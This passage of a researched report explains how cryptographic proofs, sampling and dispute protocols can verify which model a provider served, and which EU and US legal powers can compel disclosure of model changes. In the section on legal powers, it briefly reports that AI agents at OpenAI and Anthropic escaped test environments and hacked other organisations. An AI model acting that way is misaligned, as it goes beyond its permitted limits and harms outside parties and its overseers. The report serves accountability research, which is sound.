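The provider first computes a short commitment from its weights. In the *NanoZK* (2026) design, the user compares this commitment with the one announced for the model. The announcement can't come from the server that answers the questions, because a cheating server would announce the commitment for the cheaper model it was running. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) assumes that a registry publishes the commitment when the model is released. Users don't have to trust the registry if the model is open-weight, because anyone can recompute the commitment from the weights.

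The provider then has to express the model as arithmetic in a finite field. This is the set of whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime and results wrap around at p. With p = 7, for example, 5 + 4 = 2. Models normally calculate with fractions, and the rounding varies between servers. A proof needs one right answer at every step, so Sable, which Solberg built at the company MoonMath.ai, converts each weight to a whole number between −127 and 127 and specifies how to round every later result.

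Wrapping could help a provider cheat, because 3 and p + 3 count as the same number. Sable's p is about 2.1 billion, and some sums inside a large model can reach half of that. Solberg proves a limit on the result of every step, so that no result is large enough to wrap.

### Checking a matrix product

Most of a model's work is multiplying matrices. Repeating a multiplication to check it would save nothing, but Freivalds' check, a method from the 1970s, is much cheaper. Suppose a server claims that C = AB, where semicolons separate the rows:

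A = [1, 2; 3, 4], B = [5, 6; 7, 8], C = [19, 22; 43, 50]

The checker picks a random vector r, say (2, 3), and multiplies both sides by it:

- Br = (5×2 + 6×3, 7×2 + 8×3) = (28, 38)
- A(Br) = (1×28 + 2×38, 3×28 + 4×38) = (104, 236)
- Cr = (19×2 + 22×3, 43×2 + 50×3) = (104, 236)

The results match. If the server had claimed 51 instead of 50, the last number would have been 239. Multiplying two n × n matrices the standard way takes n³ multiplications, while this check takes 3n². For n = 4,096, that is about 69 billion multiplications compared with 50 million.

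A wrong product can occasionally pass. If the server had claimed (46, 48) as the second row of C, the check would have given 46×2 + 48×3 = 236, the correct total. The vector (1, 5) would have exposed this error, since it gives 286 instead of 293. When the checker draws r at random from the whole field, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/p, or about one in 2.1 billion with Sable's p. The server has to commit to C before it learns r, because otherwise it could choose an error that r won't reveal.

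### The sum-check protocol

Freivalds' check requires both A and B, and one of them contains the secret weights. With the sum-check protocol, the checker needs only a single number derived from each matrix. Take the bottom-right entry of C, which is 3×6 + 4×8 = 50. The row (3, 4) becomes the line a(x) = 3 + x, which equals 3 at x = 0 and 4 at x = 1. The column (6, 8) becomes b(x) = 6 + 2x. Their product is

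g(x) = (3 + x)(6 + 2x) = 18 + 12x + 2x²

1. The server sends g, and the checker confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 18 + 32 = 50.
2. The checker picks a random x, say 5, and calculates g(5) = 128.
3. The server supplies a(5) = 8 and b(5) = 16, with a proof that they agree with its commitments. Since 8 × 16 = 128, the checker accepts.

A server that claimed 51 would have to send a different quadratic. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so a random x exposes the false claim with probability at least 1 − 2/p.

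Longer sums need a polynomial with more variables. Each round fixes one variable at a random value and halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 products takes 12 rounds. To check a whole matrix, the protocol first combines its rows and columns into a single sum using random multipliers, much as Freivalds' check does. The protocol then turns a claim about one layer's output into a claim about its input, so the proof works backwards from the answer to the prompt. A large model needs hundreds of thousands of random values, so Sable draws them from a bigger field, with about 2¹²⁴ elements, to keep the total chance of error tiny.

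In a live exchange, the checker sends each random value after receiving the provider's previous message. These systems instead calculate each value by hashing everything the provider has written so far. The provider can then produce the whole proof alone, and anyone can check it later.

### Lookup tables for nonlinear functions

Models also use functions such as exponentials, which are awkward to build from additions and multiplications, so the two sides agree on a table of permitted inputs and their outputs. The server combines each input-output pair it used into one number, then proves that every pair is in the table.

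Suppose the table contains 1, 4 and 9, and the server used 4, 4 and 9. The server commits to how often it used each entry (0, 2 and 1 times) and then receives a random number Z. The checker tests whether

1/(Z − 4) + 1/(Z − 4) + 1/(Z − 9) = 0/(Z − 1) + 2/(Z − 4) + 1/(Z − 9)

At Z = 10, both sides equal 4/3. If the server had used 5, which isn't in the table, no set of counts would balance the equation except by a lucky choice of Z.

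Sable performs about 108 billion lookups to prove 4,096 tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model. That is far more than p, which allows another way to cheat, because p copies of a forbidden value add up to zero in the field. Solberg prevents this by splitting the lookups into 103 batches, each with fewer than p lookups.

### Proving times from 2024 to 2026

zkLLM, from 2024, showed that proofs were possible for models with billions of parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one inference by Llama 2 7B, and that checking the proof took 2.36 seconds. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *zkGPT*, reported speedups of about 185 and 279 times over two older systems. zkGPT proves GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters, in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor.

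Other researchers have tried to make proofs work for more kinds of model. *ZKTorch* (2025) describes a compiler that turns models into proofs of smaller operations and merges those proofs. In *OpenLLM*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) also build proofs from reusable parts, so a new model doesn't need a new proof system.

zkGPT covered only a single output token. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, prove every token of an answer, at about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3. Checking takes 1 to 3.7 seconds, and spreading the work over several machines raised the rate to as much as 1,855 tokens a minute.

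The table compares zkLLM with the two systems from November 2026 that have proved the largest models.

| System | Model | Work proved | Proving time | Proof size | Hides weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2 7B | One inference | 388 s | 183 kB | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401B | 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens | 223 s | 18.8 MB per request | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | No |
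| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 tokens | 398 s | 346 MiB | No |

FlashProve's model is the largest, but it uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token. According to Solberg, each FlashProve proof checks only one output token by default, the one that follows the 1,024-token prompt. FlashProve therefore checks 24 tokens in the 223 seconds. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply, but to a looser standard.

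Sable's proofs cover the whole reply, and checking the smaller of the two takes 19 seconds on one processor core. However, they aren't zero-knowledge, because each proof reveals a small part of the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal them all. Solberg therefore recommends Sable only for open-weight models. FlashProve's commitment hides the weights, but the provider has to replace it after at most 688,127 batches.

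Sable is 40 to 64 times faster per parameter and token than zkLLM was on its largest model. Part of that gain comes from a newer GPU, and part from not having to hide the weights.

Company announcements are harder to compare. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* examines a claim by Attestable, which in August 2026 advertised 53 tokens a second on one GPU without publishing its code or naming its proof system. FlashProve shows that such a rate means little unless readers know whether it counts prompt tokens or tokens checked in the answer. noze's article also notes that *NanoZK*'s figure for a model layer 768 numbers wide is a projection, because the researchers measured complete layers only up to a width of 128. By comparison, the layers of Qwen2.5-32B are 5,120 numbers wide.

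### Proving compared with ordinary inference

Solberg needed 1.86 seconds to run the 4,096-token request and about 50 times as long to prove it. The proof took about 90 times as long as a well-tuned server needs to run the same model in 8 bits. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that proving with FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as a fast server takes to read the prompt. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives a range of 70 to 95 times.

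No provider could afford to prove every answer, since that would take dozens of times as many GPUs, but occasional proofs are affordable. At public rental prices, Sable's 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents, compared with about 0.13 cents for the inference itself, so an auditor could buy 300 proofs for about $19. Proofs for a frontier model would cost more, and hiding its weights would add to the price.

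### Cryptographic assumptions

zkLLM keeps its proofs small by using elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. FlashProve and Sable use hash functions and error-correcting codes instead, which is one reason their proofs are so much larger.

Solberg's analysis from November 2026 assumes that the hash function BLAKE3 behaves like a random function, and otherwise uses only proven bounds on the codes. By this analysis, a cheat has about a 2⁻¹⁰³ chance of success per attempt. Song's fastest runs made only 72 random checks of the code, which by the proven bounds alone would give a cheat about a 2⁻⁶⁰ chance of success. Raising the number of checks to 128 reduced this to 2⁻¹⁰⁶ and hardly affected the running time.

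FlashProve seems more likely to fail because of a programming error than because of a broken hash function. Anthropic and its collaborators have proofs, checked by computer, that the protocol is sound, but they have only tested the programs that implement it.

### Bringing the prompt, randomness and reasoning effort under the proof

Sable's proof covers the full sequence of input tokens, including any system prompt. The user has to see that prompt to check the proof, so a provider can't add hidden instructions. A proof that covered only the weights would let the provider change anything else, including the prompt.

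Song proposes a way for a provider to prove that it used the prompt it committed to, without revealing the text. The provider publishes a single value, called the model ID, that commits it to the weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule. When Song altered the system prompt in one trial, the checker rejected the proof. Unauthorised edits like those to Grok's prompt would therefore require a new model ID.

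The sampling seed needs protection too because, as with DiFR, a provider that picked its own seed could try different ones until it got the answer it wanted. Sable prevents this by calculating the seed from a hash that includes a random number chosen by the user. The provider could still refuse to answer until the user's number gave the result it wanted, so Solberg suggests that users count refusals. FlashProve doesn't check sampling, and it accepts a reply that the provider has cut short, whereas Sable's proof covers the rule for when to stop.

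The proof can cover reasoning effort if the effort setting is written somewhere that the commitment covers, such as an instruction in the system prompt or a limit on thinking tokens. A change like the one users reported in GPT-5.6 Sol's hidden effort value would then be visible. Song's proof would also cover hidden reasoning without revealing it, but it wouldn't prevent the model from reasoning less under the same prompt and limit.

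### One commitment for all users

If everyone checks their answers against the same published commitment, everyone gets the same weights. A provider giving one account in a million a different model would need a second commitment, which that user's software would reject. The commitment has to be published where everyone sees the same value, as with the public logs used for attestation.

A model with the same weights can still treat people differently, even when all of the proofs are valid. The committed prompt could include a rule for customers in Ohio, or the model could respond differently depending on a name or a saved memory. With Song's model ID, the provider couldn't later add such a rule for one user without changing the ID, but an auditor would have to read the prompt to know whether it contained one from the start.

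### Limits of a valid proof

A valid proof, like an attested hash, doesn't show that the committed model is any good or, for a closed model, that it is the advertised flagship. Users still need an evaluator who has tested the weights that match that commitment. Gong and Liu (2026) argue in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that a valid proof also doesn't show that the provider did a large model's worth of computing.

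The model in the proof may also behave differently from the original, because converting it to whole numbers loses accuracy. Solberg compared the original and whole-number versions of Qwen2.5-32B, along with a common 8-bit version.

| Version | Same next token as the original | MMLU | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | – | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| Ordinary 8-bit | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
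| Sable's whole-number version | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |

The whole-number version loses little on benchmarks, but a provider that proves this version must also serve it, because the original would often give different answers. If the two versions agree on 86.3% of tokens and the disagreements are independent, a 20-token answer will be identical only about 5% of the time. Solberg's software for serving the whole-number version generated text at 79% of the speed of a standard 8-bit server when handling 32 requests at once.

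A provider could also issue proofs only to customers who ask for them and run a cheaper model for everyone else. The proofs protect the customers who receive them, but they aren't evidence about anyone else's answers.

### Proving a random sample

A provider could save money by proving only part of each calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) has the provider commit to the values passed between a model's blocks before it learns which blocks it must prove. In a single run with Llama 2 70B, proving 5 of 163 blocks took 1,259 seconds. According to Song, only three of the five were chosen at random from the interior.

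Checking three randomly chosen blocks will catch a provider that ran a different model throughout, since every block will be wrong. If half the blocks are wrong, the check misses them about one time in eight, and if only one is wrong, it misses it about 98% of the time. The random choice also has to come from outside the provider, because a provider that derives it from a hash of its own commitments can change a trivial detail and try again until none of the faked blocks are chosen. Song reports that this took 12.5 milliseconds.

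*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes revealing the values along a path through the network. Committing to the whole calculation takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes 12 milliseconds, but the proof is about 3.4 megabytes. It also includes the weights on the path, so repeated proofs would gradually leak a closed model.

Song's own system, FlashProve-Next, also samples, but it hides the weights and checks the ordinary floating-point calculation within a tolerance, so the provider can serve its model unchanged. If a share σ of the calculation is wrong, k random samples all miss it with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ. Song requires a cheating provider's overall chance of success to be below 2⁻⁴⁰, even if it retries 2⁶⁴ times. When σ is one half, 105 samples are enough, because 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹. The system samples three parts of the process separately,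 for 315 samples in all.

At this setting, a provider could fake just under half of the calculation in every answer and still pass. Lowering the threshold to 10% takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much work to produce the proof. Song argues that realistic ways of saving money, such as switching models or quantizing everything, affect far more than half of the calculation. That is probably true of a lazy provider, but one that knew the threshold could stay just below it.

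Even with sampling, these proofs are still slow. With Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, a version that takes 153 samples needed 570 seconds in total, about 103 times as long as the inference. Song, an independent researcher, hasn't yet proved that this newest version fully hides the weights, or produced a complete proof of a reply from a closed model of useful size.

Song therefore expects providers to prove no more than 1% of their answers, which would roughly double their computing costs. Like rerunning a sample of logged answers, this would probably miss a single steered user. CommitLLM generates no proofs for individual responses. Its designers at the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems report that it slows serving by 12% to 14%, and that checking an answer from Llama 3.1 70B takes 1.3 milliseconds per token.

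### Letting challengers dispute a result

A provider could also publish answers without proofs and let a challenger dispute them. The challenger runs the same model, and if the results differ, both sides reveal a hash of their work at the halfway point. If the hashes match, the disagreement began in the second half; otherwise it began in the first. They repeat this on the disputed half until a single step remains, which a referee recomputes. A million-step calculation takes about 20 rounds.

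Disputes add little computation because the referee does almost no work and honest providers rarely face them. But both sides must get exactly the same numbers, and Song reports that Verde, one such system, ensures this with software that slows inference by 58% to 98%. At least one honest challenger also needs the weights, which is an obstacle for closed models, as it is with VeriLLM. Challenges also take time, so a user may act on a false answer before the challenger wins.

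## Legal duties to disclose changes and powers to inspect

Attestation, zero-knowledge proofs and rerunning logged answers all require the provider's cooperation. A regulator can compel that cooperation, and the law can require providers to tell customers about changes. These duties are much stronger when owed to consumers in the EU than to businesses or to anyone in the United States.

### EU consumer law

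The EU has rules for any digital service that a consumer receives over a period of time, such as a monthly chatbot subscription. Under Article 19 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), a company may change the service beyond what is necessary to keep it up to the required standard only if:

- the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it;
- the change costs the consumer nothing extra;
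- the company informs the consumer clearly.

If the change harms the consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the company must also explain what will change and when, reasonably in advance and in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email. The consumer can then cancel free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later. This right doesn't apply if the company lets the consumer keep the unchanged service at no extra cost.

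The directive doesn't define "reasonably in advance", so it is unclear whether the four days' notice DeepSeek gave before its planned redirection of V4 Pro would be enough. The directive protects only consumers, so a business that builds software on an API has to rely on its contract. Consumers with free accounts can be covered if the company uses their personal data for more than running the service.

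The directive also requires the company to show that a continuing service met the required standard if a fault appears, which helps a user who can't see the servers.

### Documentation under the EU AI Act

The AI Act covers general-purpose models, which include the large language models behind chatbots. The European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out what their developers must document. Developers must keep an up-to-date technical file on each model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to regulators on request. Companies that want to build the model into their own products get separate documents explaining its capabilities and limitations, though the developer can withhold trade secrets. The public gets only a summary of the training content.

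These documents describe a model but don't record how the developer handled a particular request. A file could be complete and accurate even if the developer had moved thousands of users to a mini version the previous evening. The tenant who asked about the deposit can't use Article 53 to find out which model answered.

Developers of open-weight models don't have to prepare either set of documents unless the model poses a "systemic risk", the Act's term for very large-scale dangers from the most capable models.

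The Act also uses the word "provider" more narrowly than people in the industry do. In the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, a provider develops a model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. Resellers and hosts that run another company's model probably don't qualify. Article 53 therefore misses many of the companies with the clearest financial reason to substitute a cheaper model.

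### The Commission's powers since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties through its AI Office. WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. For a year before August, the Commission received information from developers and held technical discussions with them, but it could not fine them.

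The AI Office would normally begin with a request for information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the whole system, and companies that give incomplete or misleading answers face fines. But the Office receives only what the company writes or hands over in response.

According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office can also evaluate a model to check compliance when the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. Customers' suspicion that they are getting a cheaper model isn't enough to justify an evaluation, but serving a model that differs from the one in the developer's technical file could become a compliance matter.

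During an evaluation under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), inspectors may get access to the weights, the source code and the machines that host the model. They may also inspect and alter the system's state while the model is responding, which should let them see any hidden prompt. Their access can match that of the developer's own employees.

The Commission can make the developer switch off logging that would record what the inspectors do, which would make it harder for the developer to recognise their questions and answer them differently. The developer would still know about the evaluation, because the Commission has to request access, give its reasons and set a deadline. If inspectors tested only an endpoint set up for them, they could be fooled as Volkswagen's regulators were. Checking the weights on the live servers would be much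 safer, though it would show only what those servers were running that day.

#### Powers over apps

In 2026 the EU also strengthened the AI Office's powers over finished products. The amendments, published on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, put the Office in charge of most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model. ChatGPT and the Claude apps appear to qualify. National authorities generally still supervise systems built on another company's model, such as a shop's chatbot.

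For the products it supervises, the Office can order a company to give it access to the system and to retain data. It can also enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. These powers could cover system prompts and logged answers. An order to retain data could be important because the Commission has five years to fine a model's developer, and ordinary logs may not be kept that long.

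However, the powers exist to enforce the AI Act, which has few rules about version changes in ordinary chat apps. Under the Act, an app must make clear that users are dealing with AI, but it doesn't have to disclose which model. Stricter rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, start on 2 December 2027.

### Deceptive practices in the United States

The US has no close federal equivalent of Article 19. The Federal Trade Commission Act instead bans unfair or deceptive business practices in general. Since 1983, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has considered a statement or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably on a point that matters to their decisions.

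A reseller that charged for GPT-5 and knowingly served a small open-weight model would almost certainly fail this test. The test is harder to apply to a provider that changes a setting it never mentioned, because the FTC would have to show that the provider had led customers to expect something else. The agency could also call a change unfair, but it would then have to show substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by any benefit.

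The FTC sent civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026. An agency spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). A single unnamed source quoted by Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, said each demand is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to make executives testify.

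The marketing documents could show what the companies promised about their models. But the inquiry began after safety incidents, and neither report mentions substitution, silent updates or hidden prompts. State law offers another route. Curi reports that on the same day as the FTC's demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled users about the safety of its chatbot.

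### Federal purchases of language models

The US government can also set conditions as a customer. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. A vendor must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

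Under the order, a vendor can be open about such judgements by disclosing its system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents, and officials are to avoid demanding the weights where practicable. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, issued the implementing memo, M-26-04, in December 2025. Under the memo, agencies start with documents such as model cards and acceptable-use policies and seek more detailed information where they need it.

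A vendor can therefore satisfy the order without showing anyone its prompt. If it does hand one over, the agency learns only what the vendor disclosed at that time, and the servers may be using a different prompt a month later. To learn about later edits, the agency would need a contract that requires the vendor to report them, and ideally a hash to check.

### What each power can reach

| Power | What it can reach | Publicly known use by 6 December 2026 |
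|---|---|---|
| Commission request for information | Documents and written answers | Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about escaped AI agents |
| Commission evaluation of a model | Weights, source code, hosting machines and the running system | None |
| AI Office powers over developers' own apps | Records and system access, probably including prompts and logs | None |
| FTC civil investigative demand | Documents, written answers and testimony | Demands to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents |
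| US federal purchasing rules | Documents from the vendor, which may include the prompt | Routine purchases |

None of these powers has publicly been used to check whether customers got the model they were promised. The Commission sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after agents at both companies escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information", but that formal investigations could open in December or January.

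Legal experts doubt that the AI Act covers those incidents, because it exempts research. A case about a commercial endpoint should avoid that problem, since paying customers are already using the model. The Commission would still have to show that the substitution breached a duty in the Act.

### Providers' own promises

For business customers, the provider's own promises matter most. They differ considerably.

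| Provider | Fixed versions | Notice of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Won't change the weights or configuration behind a model ID, but may change the software around it | At least 60 days before retiring a public model, under its 2025 policy |
| Google | Stable models "usually don't change" | Two weeks by email before a "latest" alias moves |
| OpenAI | Offers snapshots through its API | Publishes change logs, and promised in 2025 to announce even subtle ChatGPT updates |
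| DeepSeek | Has moved versioned names to new models | Publishes a change log, which has contradicted an earlier announcement |

A retirement notice gives customers time to test a replacement, but doesn't protect them from changes before the retirement date. A snapshot is also available only for a limited time. In 2025 Anthropic typically listed an earliest retirement date about a year after release, so a researcher who wanted to repeat an experiment two years later might find the model gone.

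Change logs are useful only if readers can tell from them which product changed. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday chats in ChatGPT, it explained that its Work and Codex products would keep the existing version. The same name then covered two versions, but anyone who read the announcement could tell them apart.

Most of these promises appear in technical documentation or blog posts, and the terms of service usually let the company change its service, so a business customer may struggle to enforce the promises as contract terms. Consumers have stronger protection because, under EU law, a company's public statements help determine whether a service is up to standard, and in the US a false statement can be deceptive wherever the company makes it.

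### A week of lower reasoning effort

Suppose a provider cuts its chatbot's reasoning effort for one week to save computing power and tells nobody. The menu still shows "high", but the model does much less thinking, as users reported of GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026.

For a consumer in Germany with a monthly subscription, the provider probably had to announce the cut. The provider changed the service for its own benefit, and Article 19 requires clear information even about minor changes. The provider could argue that "high" was never a fixed amount of thinking, so adjusting it was part of the service it sold. This argument is serious if the contract describes effort as variable, but weak if the provider advertised "high" as its most thorough setting.

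Users are entitled to advance notice and can cancel only if the harm was more than minor. If the model's success rate on the user's tasks fell from 80% to 77%, a court might well call that minor. If it fell to 50%, the provider should have warned users beforehand. A consumer told on the first day could then cancel until day 30, more than three weeks after normal effort had returned. A consumer who was never told could argue that the 30 days had not begun.

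Users would lose the right to cancel if the provider let them keep the old level at no extra cost. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort in 2026, it showed users a dialog box and let them switch back. This put it in a much stronger legal position than a provider that secretly changed what "high" effort meant.

The AI Act would probably not have required the provider to tell users about the cut in effort. In the US, the cut would be unlawful only if it was unfair or misled customers, and keeping the label "high" would help the FTC argue that it misled them. A business using the API would have to look for a promise that covered effort. Anthropic's promise about the "configuration" behind a model ID might cover it, but OpenAI's promise about subtle updates concerned ChatGPT, not the API.

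Even if the law supports the German consumer, they may never learn about the cut, because the provider has the records that would reveal it.

### The case against announcing every change

Providers have three main reasons for not announcing every change, and the first is that changes are frequent. A large service may change its software several times a day, and customers would soon ignore emails about harmless edits. But large changes seem much rarer, at less than one per endpoint per year in Chauvin and colleagues' log probability survey. Providers could list every change in a dated public log and email customers only about changes to the model, its default effort or its main instructions, and about anything that measurably worsened the results.

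Security is a better reason to delay disclosure. Announcing a fix before it reaches every server could help attackers, and describing a new safeguard in detail could show people how to avoid it. Anthropic made a similar argument about its hidden limits on Claude Fable 5. A provider could announce a security fix after installing it, and tell users that a safeguard had affected their answer without revealing what triggered it. Article 19 already exempts changes needed to keep the service up to standard, which should cover many repairs, although the directive separately requires companies to tell consumers about necessary updates.

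Trade secrets justify less secrecy than providers might want. A competitor would learn very little from a notice that a model's default effort setting had fallen from high to medium. Regulators who inspect the weights and prompts must protect business secrets, so a company can't reasonably refuse them access on confidentiality grounds.
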